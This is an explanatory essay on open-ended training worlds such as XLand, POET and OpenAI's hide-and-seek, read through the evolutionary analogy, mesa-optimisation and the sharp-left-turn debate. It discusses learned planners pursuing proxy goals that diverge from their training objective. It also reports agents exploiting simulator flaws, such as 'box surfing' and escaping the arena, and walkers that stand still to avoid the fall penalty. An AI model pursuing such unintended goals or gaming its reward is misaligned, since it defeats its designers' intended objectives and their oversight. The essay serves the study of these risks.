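# Open-ended training worlds as recreations of the conditions that produced human intelligence

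## Evolution as the precedent for a learned planner

In open-ended training, an AI agent (a program that acts in some environment) practises on new tasks that an algorithm keeps supplying. Since 2019 several research groups have built worlds for this purpose, including DeepMind's XLand, a vast set of machine-generated three-dimensional games. Part of the appeal is that evolution offers a precedent. People can imagine the consequences of different actions and choose on that basis. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced this ability over a very long time, in a varied and changing world full of rivals. If such conditions produced a general planner once, a simulated version of them might do it again. That planner would be useful but also hazardous, since it could plan towards something its makers never intended.

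### How the training works

Most of these projects use reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing game in which the agent earns one point for finishing the track and nothing otherwise. The point counts for less the later it comes, so the agent scores higher by driving fast.

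An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the task and the history of observations and actions to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent sets the weights by computing which small change to each one would improve the score, making all those changes, and repeating the process millions of times. The procedure does not specify how the network should achieve a high score.

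An agent that practises in only one room tends to learn behaviour that works only in that room. Designers address this with procedural generation, using an algorithm to place walls, ramps and objects in more rooms than any team could draw by hand. In open-ended training, new tasks must also get harder as the agent improves, so that they are neither already mastered nor too hard to learn.

### An optimiser that another optimiser made

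In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) turned the evolutionary precedent into an argument about machine learning. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possibilities, such as plans or actions, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works, regardless of its results. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

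Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through settings of the weights. The network it finds usually does no searching of its own, like the bottle cap. But gradient descent could also find a network that runs its own search, and then there would be two optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues call the outer one the base optimiser and the network a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

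*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses natural selection as an illustration. To a first approximation, natural selection selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an organism's genes at spreading through its own offspring and those of its relatives. A plant relies on responses that selection has already tuned. Humans have tuned responses too, but they also search through possible plans, which lets them do things without precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers. Natural selection is therefore the base optimiser, and humans are mesa-optimisers, meaning optimisers produced by another optimiser.

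People choose between plans by how well they serve things like food, company, sex and freedom from pain, rather than by genetic fitness. Hardly anyone cares about the frequency of their genes in the population, and some people decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues think this was to be expected, because the things people care about were easy to act on and correlated well enough with reproduction in the ancestral environment. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also couldn't have learned from anything they saw that DNA existed.

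"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the comparison with evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but says it is unlikely to hold up under close scrutiny. The paper's case for expecting mesa-optimisers in machine learning is based instead on an analysis of tasks.

### Which tasks favour search

The alternative to a mesa-optimiser is a heuristic policy, a learned mapping from situations to actions that is applied without weighing future consequences. For tic-tac-toe, a few rules give perfect play, so there is no pressure on a base optimiser to find anything more sophisticated. For chess and Go, the best programs of 2019 used a hand-coded search through possible continuations. Hubinger and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity of positions. Most positions in a game of Go are new, and a search can work out a move for the current position, whereas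 a heuristic must already work for positions that have never come up before.

They give a small model of this. Measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is one halving of the set of candidates, so that picking the best of 1,024 takes ten. Let an environment contain N different situations, each of which needs its own policy. The base optimiser has P bits to spend. It can spend some of them, f(x), on building a search routine that contributes x bits of choosing in whatever situation the agent meets. The rest goes on tuning fixed responses and has to stretch over all N situations. Each situation then receives

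(P − f(x)) / N + x

and the base optimiser settles on the x that makes this sum largest.

As an invented example, if P is 1,000 bits, a search routine that contributes 10 bits in each situation might use up 400 of them. With one situation, tuning alone delivers 1,000 bits and adding the routine reduces the total to 610, so search is a waste. With 100 situations, tuning alone delivers 10 bits to each, compared with 16 with the routine. Search is better once there are more than 40 situations. In general, an extra bit of search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than N bits from the base optimiser, so when N is enormous, almost any search is worthwhile.

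The argument is weakest in its assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Readers of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version that Hubinger and colleagues posted to an online forum, soon criticized this assumption. One pointed out that the language model GPT-2 handled many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If tasks share a solution, tuning does not have to be spread across all of them. This matters for procedural generation because a generator may produce billions of rooms that pose the same few problems in different layouts, and only the distinct problems count toward N in the model.

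Another reader doubted that search generalises as well as claimed, since it does so only if the system can tell what its options are, what each would lead to and how good that would be. The game-playing program AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess to search with, and even with its search switched off it plays at about International Master level, by one estimate in the thread. The same reader suspected that a big enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance. Someone replied with a game designed to defeat heuristics. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string, a function scrambles the string after every turn, and the first player wins if the result after ten turns begins with a 1. The only way to play it well is to calculate ahead. The sceptic conceded the case and narrowed the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of them.

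A second pressure towards search is that base optimisers tend to favour simple solutions, and a search routine can be a very compact way to specify complicated behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a learned program that receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish, but is only ever trained on one maze. A list of turns would succeed, and so would a general path-finder, which explores outward from the start, marks where it has been, and stops at the exit. If the maze has 10,000 junctions with two ways on at each, the list takes about 10,000 bits, while the path-finder takes roughly a few thousand, whatever the size of the maze. With twenty junctions, the list takes only 20 bits and is much shorter than the path-finder. When the maze is large enough, a base optimiser with a strong enough preference for short programs will select the path-finder, which solves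 every maze although it was trained on one.

So one task can be enough to produce a learned planner, if it is complicated and the pressure for brevity is strong. "Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes forces that work against planners. Running a search takes longer than reading an answer from a list, so any pressure for speed favours ready-made responses. Gradient descent also moves by small improvements, and if a partly formed path-finder doesn't improve performance, the base optimiser may never reach a complete one. Evolution had a push towards brevity that ordinary machine learning lacks, because it worked on DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets each weight individually.

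The third task feature on the authors' list, and the most speculative, is the presence of humans. To predict people, a system has to reason about what they want and how they will try to get it, and it might use the same reasoning to make its own choices. A forum reader objected that a system able to reason about photosynthesis is not thereby able to photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer parallel, but the reader was unsure whether the inference holds even there. Another reader extended the argument from humans to any opponent that optimises. This is the version relevant to open-ended worlds, where rival agents are common and people are usually absent.

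If diverse tasks encourage mesa-optimisers, restricting tasks should make them rarer, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest this as a possible precaution. Developers could build many AI services, each trained for a narrow job, that together cover what a single general system could do. Open-ended training instead deliberately exposes one system to a wide range of tasks.

### Telling the possibilities apart

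Suppose an agent has trained for a long time in generated rooms where it has to touch a golden cube. The cube is always on the highest surface in the room and a ramp always leads up to it, though loose boards and crates are often in the way. Testers then put the agent in a room where the cube is on a ledge and there is no ramp. The agent moves some objects around, a board ends up leaning against the ledge, and the agent walks up it and touches the cube. Several quite different mechanisms could have produced this behavior.

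The agent may have been following a heuristic policy. Training in cluttered rooms could easily have taught it to shove loose objects around whenever the cube is in sight and the way is blocked, and a shoved board sometimes lands in a useful place. The testers can check by offering a board that is plainly too short, with a long one further off. An agent acting from habit will shove the short board as readily as it would a long one. Shoving the short board would be stronger evidence of habit than choosing the long one would be of planning, because a more complex habit might take account of length.

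The agent may instead have learned during the attempt, with its weights fixed and only its memory changing. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the standard method, which is to make the policy depend on all the agent's observations, actions and rewards so far, and to train it on many tasks. The agent then learns to change its behaviour as information arrives. It can try the short board, find that it doesn't reach, and avoid it afterwards. Testers can identify this kind of learning if the agent does badly on its first attempt and well on its fifth in the same room, and the improvement disappears when they wipe its memory. The agent doesn't need foresight to improve this way, because it can simply repeat whatever worked last time. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless regarded this line of research as the closest that machine learning had come to mesa-optimisation by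 2019.

A world model is information inside the agent that predicts what its actions will do to its surroundings. (Usage varies, and Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous".) To look for one, researchers train a simple read-out on the network's internal activity and test whether it can recover what state the board would be in after a push, including pushes the agent never makes. There is also theoretical support for expecting world models in capable agents. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly observable settings, to agents that choose their actions partly at random, and to less general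 agents. But in the proof, an outsider gives the agent many goals and reconstructs the environment from its choices. The agent itself need not use the information to compare courses of action.

This is planning, which means choosing an action by first working out the likely consequences of several candidates. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) requires that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be guided by them when it acts. In the ledge room, a read-out taken before the first move should show a route from the long board to the ledge to the cube. The agent should replace a flawed route with a better one. If the experimenters overwrite the plan inside the network so that it features a different board, the agent should fetch that board. Behaviour alone gives weaker evidence. *An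 investigation of model-free planning* (2019) counts an agent's solving more problems when given extra time to compute before moving as a mark of planning, but Bush and colleagues point out that other mechanisms might produce the same effect.

Mesa-optimisation overlaps with planning but is not the same. A chess program with a hand-written search plans, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because its programmers supplied the search. Conversely, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) reports evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can learn to solve a small fitting problem internally while predicting a sequence. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives conditions under which a one-layer transformer learns to do this. These networks optimise something, but they do not choose actions in a world or predict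 the consequences of actions.

For the ledge agent, the testers need to find both a learned search and the criterion it uses to score plans. They could put the cube on the floor and leave the ledge bare. If the agent still fetches a board and climbs to the empty ledge, training seems to have taught it to seek height, which had always come with the cube. This result would only be suggestive, since a habit of climbing would look much the same. Hubinger said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that a model with an internal objective and a model with a bundle of heuristics can behave identically throughout training and then differently in new situations. Telling them apart requires examining the models' internal workings.

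### One success, and a second trial

Human evolution shows that a blind process can produce a general planner, but not that it is likely to. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explain why. If human-level intelligence arose on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, the inhabitants of that planet would still look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if it arose on nearly all of them.

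Other animals provide some evidence, because an observer could exist without them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, so octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports strong evidence that birds and mammals also evolved their brain regions for complex cognition independently. These cases make it less likely that every step towards intelligence was a rare accident. They are not evidence about the last step, since no other lineage has reached human-level abilities, and all of them started with neurons, which evolved only once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the problem can be partly or wholly answered, depending on disputed questions about what we can infer from our own existence.

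Open-ended training worlds are the nearest thing to a second trial of the evolution of intelligence. In the purest cases, the agents start from random weights and have no human examples to copy, so any planning they do must come from the training and the network's design. A language model, by contrast, learns from text written by people who could already plan. Researchers also see the result whether the trial succeeds or fails, whereas evolved observers can only find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet. The training world need not closely resemble nature. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment that rewards abstract reasoning would probably be more efficient than a faithful copy of the ancestral one. A failure would be weaker evidence than a success, though, because these experiments are tiny compared with natural evolution.

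## Proposals to recreate evolution's conditions, and objections to the analogy

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) set out a plan for deliberately producing general intelligence with AI-generating algorithms, while Hubinger and colleagues were warning that varied tasks might produce a planner by accident. Clune argued that most AI researchers follow a manual path, inventing building blocks such as memory modules and attention mechanisms one at a time and assuming that somebody will eventually combine dozens or hundreds of them into a thinking machine. An AI-generating algorithm would start from something simple and learn both the blocks and how to arrange them. Clune thought this approach more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but was very unsure.

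One argument for having AI systems learn as much as possible, rather than designing them by hand, comes from the history of computer vision. Engineers spent decades choosing which edges and textures a program should look for, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features overtook those programs. The other argument is that evolution, which Clune calls a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm", produced the human mind from the simplest replicators, so learning as much as possible is the only approach that people already know can work.

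Clune's plan has three pillars: searching automatically for the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm (as in meta-reinforcement learning), and generating the environments in which the agent trains. Researchers had worked on architectures and learning rules for decades, but hardly anyone had worked on generating environments, which he expected to be the hardest of the three.

### Why environments are hard to generate

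A generator needs a score for choosing which environments to make. Clune thinks that scoring environments by how intelligent their agents become would fail, even if people could agree on how to measure intelligence. If someone tried to breed intelligence from bacteria by giving them IQ tests, every bacterium would score zero, and the breeder couldn't tell which to keep. A score can also be deceptive, meaning that the steps that improve it lead to a dead end. A company that paid its engineers only for heating food faster would have got better ovens but no microwave, because the microwave came out of work on radar.

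Clune prefers to set no target. On Earth, organisms kept creating niches for other organisms: gazelles created one for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them. General intelligence arose as the solution to one of the problems this process produced, although it was never a target. To imitate this, Clune tentatively suggests rewarding the generator for an environment if agents trained elsewhere learn it faster than agents starting from scratch, and if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them to learn anything from it. Faster learning shows that the new environment shares some structure with the old ones, which rules out arbitrary puzzles. Clune did not expect this rule to work without a lot more research.

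The generator's format also limits which environments it can produce. If the format describes an obstacle course using only a few numbers for the width of gaps and the height of tree stumps, it can't produce a door or a chessboard. Clune coined the term "Darwin Complete" for a format that can express any possible learning environment. Such a format also includes an immense number of useless environments, and searching through them may be hopeless. A physics simulator would narrow the search but rule out some environments.

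### Rivals as a supply of new problems

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind proposed that other organisms supply evolution with new problems. Their first example is a solitaire version of Go, in which one player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns this into ordinary Go, which people have studied for millennia.

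Leibo and colleagues call the labour of designing enough good environments the "problem problem". Interacting learners can reduce that labour, because whenever one of them improves, the others face a new task. The paper calls the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum. The agents don't have to explore deliberately, because each can keep doing what works best at the moment until a rival finds a counter to it and forces it to change. Cooperation can have the same effect. A village that wants to stop overgrazing needs someone to enforce the limit, but everyone would rather leave that job to a neighbour, so solving the first problem creates a second.

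An autocurriculum can also cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a population that learns to play paper gives its opponents a reason to learn scissors, which leads to rock and then back to paper. Something similar happens in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself, if the agent forgets how to beat its earlier versions. Designers usually respond by keeping a large and varied archive of old versions as opponents. Leibo and colleagues think humans escaped such cycles through culture. Every animal has rivals, but only humans have a cultural memory long enough for inventions to build on one another, and a large population is less likely to lose a skill when an expert dies.

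Clune doubted that rivals would be enough, because in self-play only the opponents change. Agents that practise virtual football will never learn to drive or write poetry, however long they train, because the game contains no cars or poems. Leibo and colleagues were also unsure, and answered "Perhaps not" when they asked whether autocurricula would generate enough diversity. The two proposals complement each other fairly well, because the generator supplies a range of tasks and the rivals make each task harder over time.

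### Easy paths and hard paths

Even a world with both features might produce only narrow skills. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo framed this worry in terms of a loss landscape, where each point is one setting of a network's weights and its height is how badly that network does in training. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to move downhill. Ngo asks how much lower generally intelligent networks lie than others, and whether the landscape slopes towards them or training would get stuck in a dip on the way.

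The easy paths hypothesis is that in many environments, general intelligence does far better than anything else and the gradients lead to it. The hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complicated ones made up of many tasks. Hard paths could be true even if general intelligence were the best solution almost everywhere, because gradient descent might still never reach it, as with the path-finder in the maze example.

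Ngo's main evidence for hard paths is the history of AI. People once expected chess to require general intelligence, and then expected the same of later games. Yet the programs that mastered chess, Go and StarCraft could each do little else. Anyone who proposes a new set of tasks should be able to explain why those tasks would require general intelligence when the games did not.

Many features of our ancestors and their surroundings may have helped intelligence evolve, even though nobody designed the ancestral environment to encourage it. Ngo lists large groups, the calories in cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection and the possibility of infidelity, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching and of spotting people who break norms, dexterous fingers, vocal ability and sharp senses. If intelligence required all of these at once, a designer who left one out of a training world might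 fail to produce it. Some would be hard to include, such as dexterous fingers, which are only useful where there are things to handle freely. The best video games of 2020 were far from allowing that.

To test intuitions about this, Ngo imagines giving animal species as many neurons as humans have, without adding weight or using more energy. Their brains then evolve but their bodies do not, and humans never interfere. If easy paths are common, many species should be able to do advanced mathematics or work out scientific laws after a hundred million years or so. Ngo expects that most could not, because they are too solitary, have no use for language, or cannot handle tools. Nobody can run this experiment, so Ngo's guess illustrates the hypothesis more than it supports it.

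Ngo's readers disagreed about whether a lack of suitable environments was holding AI back. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, pointed out that no one had ever failed at Go because they lacked a Go simulator. He said researchers were still struggling to get a single agent to play the 57 standard Atari games, and more games would not have helped them. Ngo replied that the question was whether better environments would bring faster progress. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they suddenly had 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future.

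Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, suggested that evolution had been slow because the abilities to speak and to understand speech are each useless without the other. A network that trains on human text does not have to solve this problem. Ngo accepted the point and amended the essay. They still disagreed about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Byrnes thought it had the wrong architecture for reasoning, whereas Ngo suspected that predicting text does not demand much reasoning, in which case a better architecture might not help.

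Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, had expected general AI to take longer than many colleagues did, largely because it seemed plausible that a suitable training environment would be hard to design. GPT-3 was general enough that Shah thought it more likely that such an environment would be easy to design, and Ngo agreed that it was evidence in that direction. Later language models added to this evidence because they reason well, though developers added other kinds of training to text prediction. But these models learn from human writing, so their success is weaker evidence about worlds where agents start from nothing.

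### What one planet's history can tell

Ngo was careful about human evolution because of the selection effect Shulman and Bostrom described, in which observers always find that their planet was good enough to produce them. How much this weakens the evolutionary argument depends on a dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a story. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how the coin landed.

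Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one person in a hundred is after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. If you add the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for worlds with more observers. Tails is then a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and the two are equally likely once you see that you are in the first ten.

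The reasoning in the coin example also applies to how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. If you use self-sampling alone, the selection effect remains in full, and you have to rely on other evidence, such as the abilities of other animals. Adding self-indication strongly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because the universe would then contain far more observers like us. Someone who initially gave equal odds to intelligence evolving on most planets with life and on only one in 10^1000 of them would end up favouring the first by about 10^1000 to one. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could outweigh almost any physical evidence, and that many people will object to settling a question about biology in that way.

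The evidence from other animals is also open to question. Crows bend wire into hooks and elephants use tools, but their brains may work in ways that evolution could not have extended to human-level thought. These animals may also not be fully independent cases. One commentator pointed to old fossil data in which brain size relative to body size stagnated throughout the age of the dinosaurs and rose only after the extinction that ended it. If that is right, crows, elephants and people may all owe their intelligence to that extinction.

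### The cost of a replay

Even if evolution did not need much luck, replaying it would require a great deal of computing. Shulman and Bostrom start with the world's roughly 10^19 insects. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, that makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiply by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and billions with a detailed one. They estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

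Japan's K computer, which they name as the fastest of the time, reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were then getting ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century of progress would multiply speed by about 10^15, which reaches only the bottom of the range.

An engineer could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acted on things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. A larger brain also uses more energy and delays maturity, so selection often did not favor greater intelligence. Removing such inefficiencies might reduce the computation needed by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude, but Shulman and Bostrom had no way to tell which. Clune's hope that an AI-generating algorithm can do without "a planet-sized computer" depends on the savings being near the high end of that range.

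Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of when AI would transform the economy used a similar calculation. Cotra put evolution's total at about 10^41 operations and used it as a rough upper limit on what training could take. This is towards the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which works out at 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure is an upper limit only if one run of evolution would probably succeed. If intelligence arises on one planet in a million, the expected computation is a million times larger. The estimate is now mostly of historical interest, because language models reached broad abilities with far less computation by learning from human text.

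### Does evolution predict how trained AI will behave?

Researchers also use evolution to argue about what would happen if training did produce general intelligence. Some AI safety researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not. Human history looks like an example, because selection improved brains slowly for millions of years, and then people went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little genetic change.

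Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates per second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one update per generation. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope argues that AI developers can't produce a similar jump by saving learning that was previously lost, because they already put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result.

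This argument applies only partly to meta-reinforcement learning, where what the agent learns in memory during a task disappears when the task ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies, though on a much smaller scale. Pope knew of such methods but doubted that learning within tasks would ever outweigh the outer training process by several orders of magnitude, because that would be an inefficient use of computing.

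After Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, one critic questioned its biology. Animals pass on what they have learned or built in many ways, including teaching, imitation and beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about a tenth of the neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which suggests that monkeys are well equipped to copy their parents. If animals could already learn from their parents, something else must have been missing. The critic suspects that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas replicate and compete across many brains, and that humans happened by chance on whatever started it. The same could happen to AI systems. A reader defended Pope by arguing that imitation passes on a movement without the reason for it, so the skill does not improve from one generation to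 the next. Nobody knows enough about early humans to settle this, and Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why the jump happened.

Pope also rejects the use of human evolution as an example of a trained system that pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. Each person today is a new brain that has learned from modern experience since birth, so Pope compares ancient and modern humans to separate training runs rather than to one trained system moved to a new setting. Another reader answered that the two-level structure, in which evolution shapes brains that then learn, doesn't matter. Any search for something that scores well can settle on goals that merely correlated with the score, and most of these will stop matching it in new situations. Pope replied that it matters what the search adjusts, because genes set up a brain's tendencies to learn, while a network's weights specify behaviour much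 more directly. The reader still saw no reason to expect networks to pick the right goal by default. Neither side cited experiments.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell claims human evolution as a success for alignment. If natural selection optimises for the number of gene copies, humans score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually turned against reproduction, archaeologists should be finding the ruins of earlier civilisations that became intelligent and stopped reproducing. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023, contrasts this view with the older argument that people invented condoms once they could reason about their genes.

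Cannell's critics replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large populations. In a habitat with limited room, a gene will spread to the whole species if its carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, even if each copy slightly lowers everyone's fertility and the species then dies out. The critics added that many people knowingly have fewer children than they could. Cannell answered that humans are a success on any reasonable measure and that only the fate of the species counts. Byrnes objected that history so far fits many measures of success equally well, such as the number of copies of DNA molecules or of the same information in any medium. If people ever moved their minds into computers, evolution would have succeeded by some of these measures and failed completely by others.

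Cannell is right that the species has not failed so far, but judging the species as a whole is a lenient standard for AI. A species can survive when many of its members ignore reproduction, because others make up for them. A developer who releases a million copies of one trained system has no such protection, because they all share the same goal.

### Conditions to look for

Researchers differ in how openly they claim evolution as a model. Leibo and colleagues state the connection outright. Clune models AI-generating algorithms on evolution but refuses to call them an "evolutionary approach", because gradient descent could do the outer search and many machine-learning researchers dismiss anything with that label. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), the paper from OpenAI's hide-and-seek project, took the word "autocurricula" from Leibo and colleagues. DeepMind's XLand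 team said it aimed to produce generally capable agents, so seeing XLand as a replay of evolution is an interpretation.

Whatever its stated aim, a project can meet some of evolution's conditions and miss others. Six of them recur in these arguments:

| Evolutionary condition | What to look for in a training world |
|---|---|
| Varied and changing problems | Many distinct problems that change over time, and not one problem in many layouts |
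| Adapting rivals | Other agents that learn as well, so that old solutions stop working |
| Selection by results | Performance alone decides what survives, with no human solutions to copy |
| Learning within a lifetime | Agents that improve during a task while their weights stay fixed |
| Inheritance of learned behaviour | A way for later agents to pick up what earlier ones discovered |
| Great length | Training that continues for a very long time without running out of things to learn |

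## First experiments with co-evolving tasks and rivals, 2019 to 2020

Clune and colleagues at Uber AI Labs had already built a small working example of Clune's idea of generating environments. Their system, POET, generates obstacle courses while it trains walkers to cross them. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, took their inspiration from natural evolution, which produced both the leaves on tall trees and the giraffes that eat them. Later in 2019 OpenAI used rivals instead of a generator, and in 2020 researchers at Berkeley and Google made the generator act as a kind of rival.

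### Obstacle courses that change with the walkers

POET's agent is a simulated two-legged walker, seen from the side, that must cross stumps, gaps, steps and rough ground. A small network takes 24 numbers as input, such as joint angles and distances to obstacles, and controls the motors in the hips and knees. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. It has solved a course when it reaches the far end with at least 230 points.

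A course is a short list of numbers, such as the range of stump heights and the range of gap widths. POET starts with flat ground and a walker with random weights, and always keeps each course paired with one walker. It then repeats these steps:

1. When a walker scores at least 200 on its course, POET copies the course and randomly changes some of its numbers, for example making the stumps slightly higher.
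2. POET tries each new course with the walker from the old one. It keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300, since a lower score suggests that the course is too hard to learn from and a higher one that it is too easy. Among the courses that pass, it prefers those least like the ones it already has. When there are too many courses, the oldest drop out.
3. Every walker trains on its own course. POET makes 512 slightly altered versions of the walker's weights, scores them all, and shifts the weights towards the versions that did well.
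4. At intervals, POET tries every walker on every other course. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one training step, a copy of the visitor replaces it.

In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which worked well enough that further training never got it to stand up. POET then added small stumps to a copy of the course. The crouching walker kept tripping on them, but after several hundred rounds the walker there learned to stand and jump. POET moved a copy of it back to the flat course, where it replaced the croucher and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the croucher after the same amount of training. About half of all attempts to replace a course's walker with a better one succeeded.

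The team also checked whether walkers could learn the hard courses directly. They trained new walkers from scratch, by the same method, on three courses that POET had generated and solved, with wide gaps, rugged hills and high stumps. The best of five attempts on each course scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, while POET's walkers had scored above 230. The new walkers had learned to avoid the penalty for falling by stopping in front of a difficult obstacle until time ran out.

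In a second comparison, new walkers trained on a conventional curriculum that began on flat ground and moved in small steps straight towards the target course, with as much computation as POET had used to solve it. This often worked for the easiest targets but failed on the harder ones. Without transfers, POET itself solved no courses in the hardest category.

The comparisons favour POET somewhat, because every target was a course that POET had happened to solve. Nobody tested whether POET could reach a course chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues say it might not. The comparisons still show that the same training method can succeed or fail on a course depending on what the walker practised before. Ngo's question about easy and hard paths therefore has no single answer for a given task, because a path that is hard from a random start can be easy for a walker that has learned a skill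 elsewhere.

POET eventually stopped producing new challenges. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers at the time and that the system later solved. In the original version, this count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds because the short list of numbers describing each course allowed little variety. The new version drew each landscape with a small network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. A network of this kind can in principle produce any landscape.

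It also needed a new way to tell whether a landscape was really different. The team ranked all the walkers, past and present, by their scores on each landscape, and counted a landscape as new if it put them in an unfamiliar order. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air comes last on flat ground, where the habit wastes energy, but first among high stumps. With these changes the count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, which took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. But the team expected it to level off eventually, because the walker could physically cross only so many obstacle courses.

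The walkers tended to be specialists. POET as a whole handled many different courses, but each walker trained on one course at a time. In the model from Hubinger and colleagues, variety favours search only when a single agent has to handle it, so POET put little pressure on its walkers to plan. Their networks also had no memory and only two hidden layers of 40 units, which gave them little capacity to work out the consequences of an action.

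### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek project kept the same game throughout and relied on opponents to supply new problems. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes an arena with randomly placed walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes, in which one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers cannot move for the first 40% of the game, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders get a reward of 1 whenever all of them are out of sight and −1 whenever a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite reward. Agents are also penalized for straying too far outside the arena, but they get no other rewards, including for using boxes or ramps.

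All the agents shared the same network weights and trained against each other, starting from random behaviour. At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together or against walls and lock them, making shelters the seekers could not see into. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Only 10 million games after that, the hiders responded by dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before they built anything.

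The researchers thought this would be the end, because the seekers had lost their only tool. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing the ramp to get on top of the box, and riding the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" relied on an oversight in the simulator that let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. If an agent held the box beneath it, the box moved too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

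Agents found other loopholes, such as hiders who escaped from the arena behind a shield of boxes. Selection by results rewards any behaviour that wins, whether or not the designers meant to allow it, so agents also learn to exploit mistakes in the training world. The designers had not foreseen the last two strategies in the sequence, which makes it stronger evidence that rivals can generate new problems.

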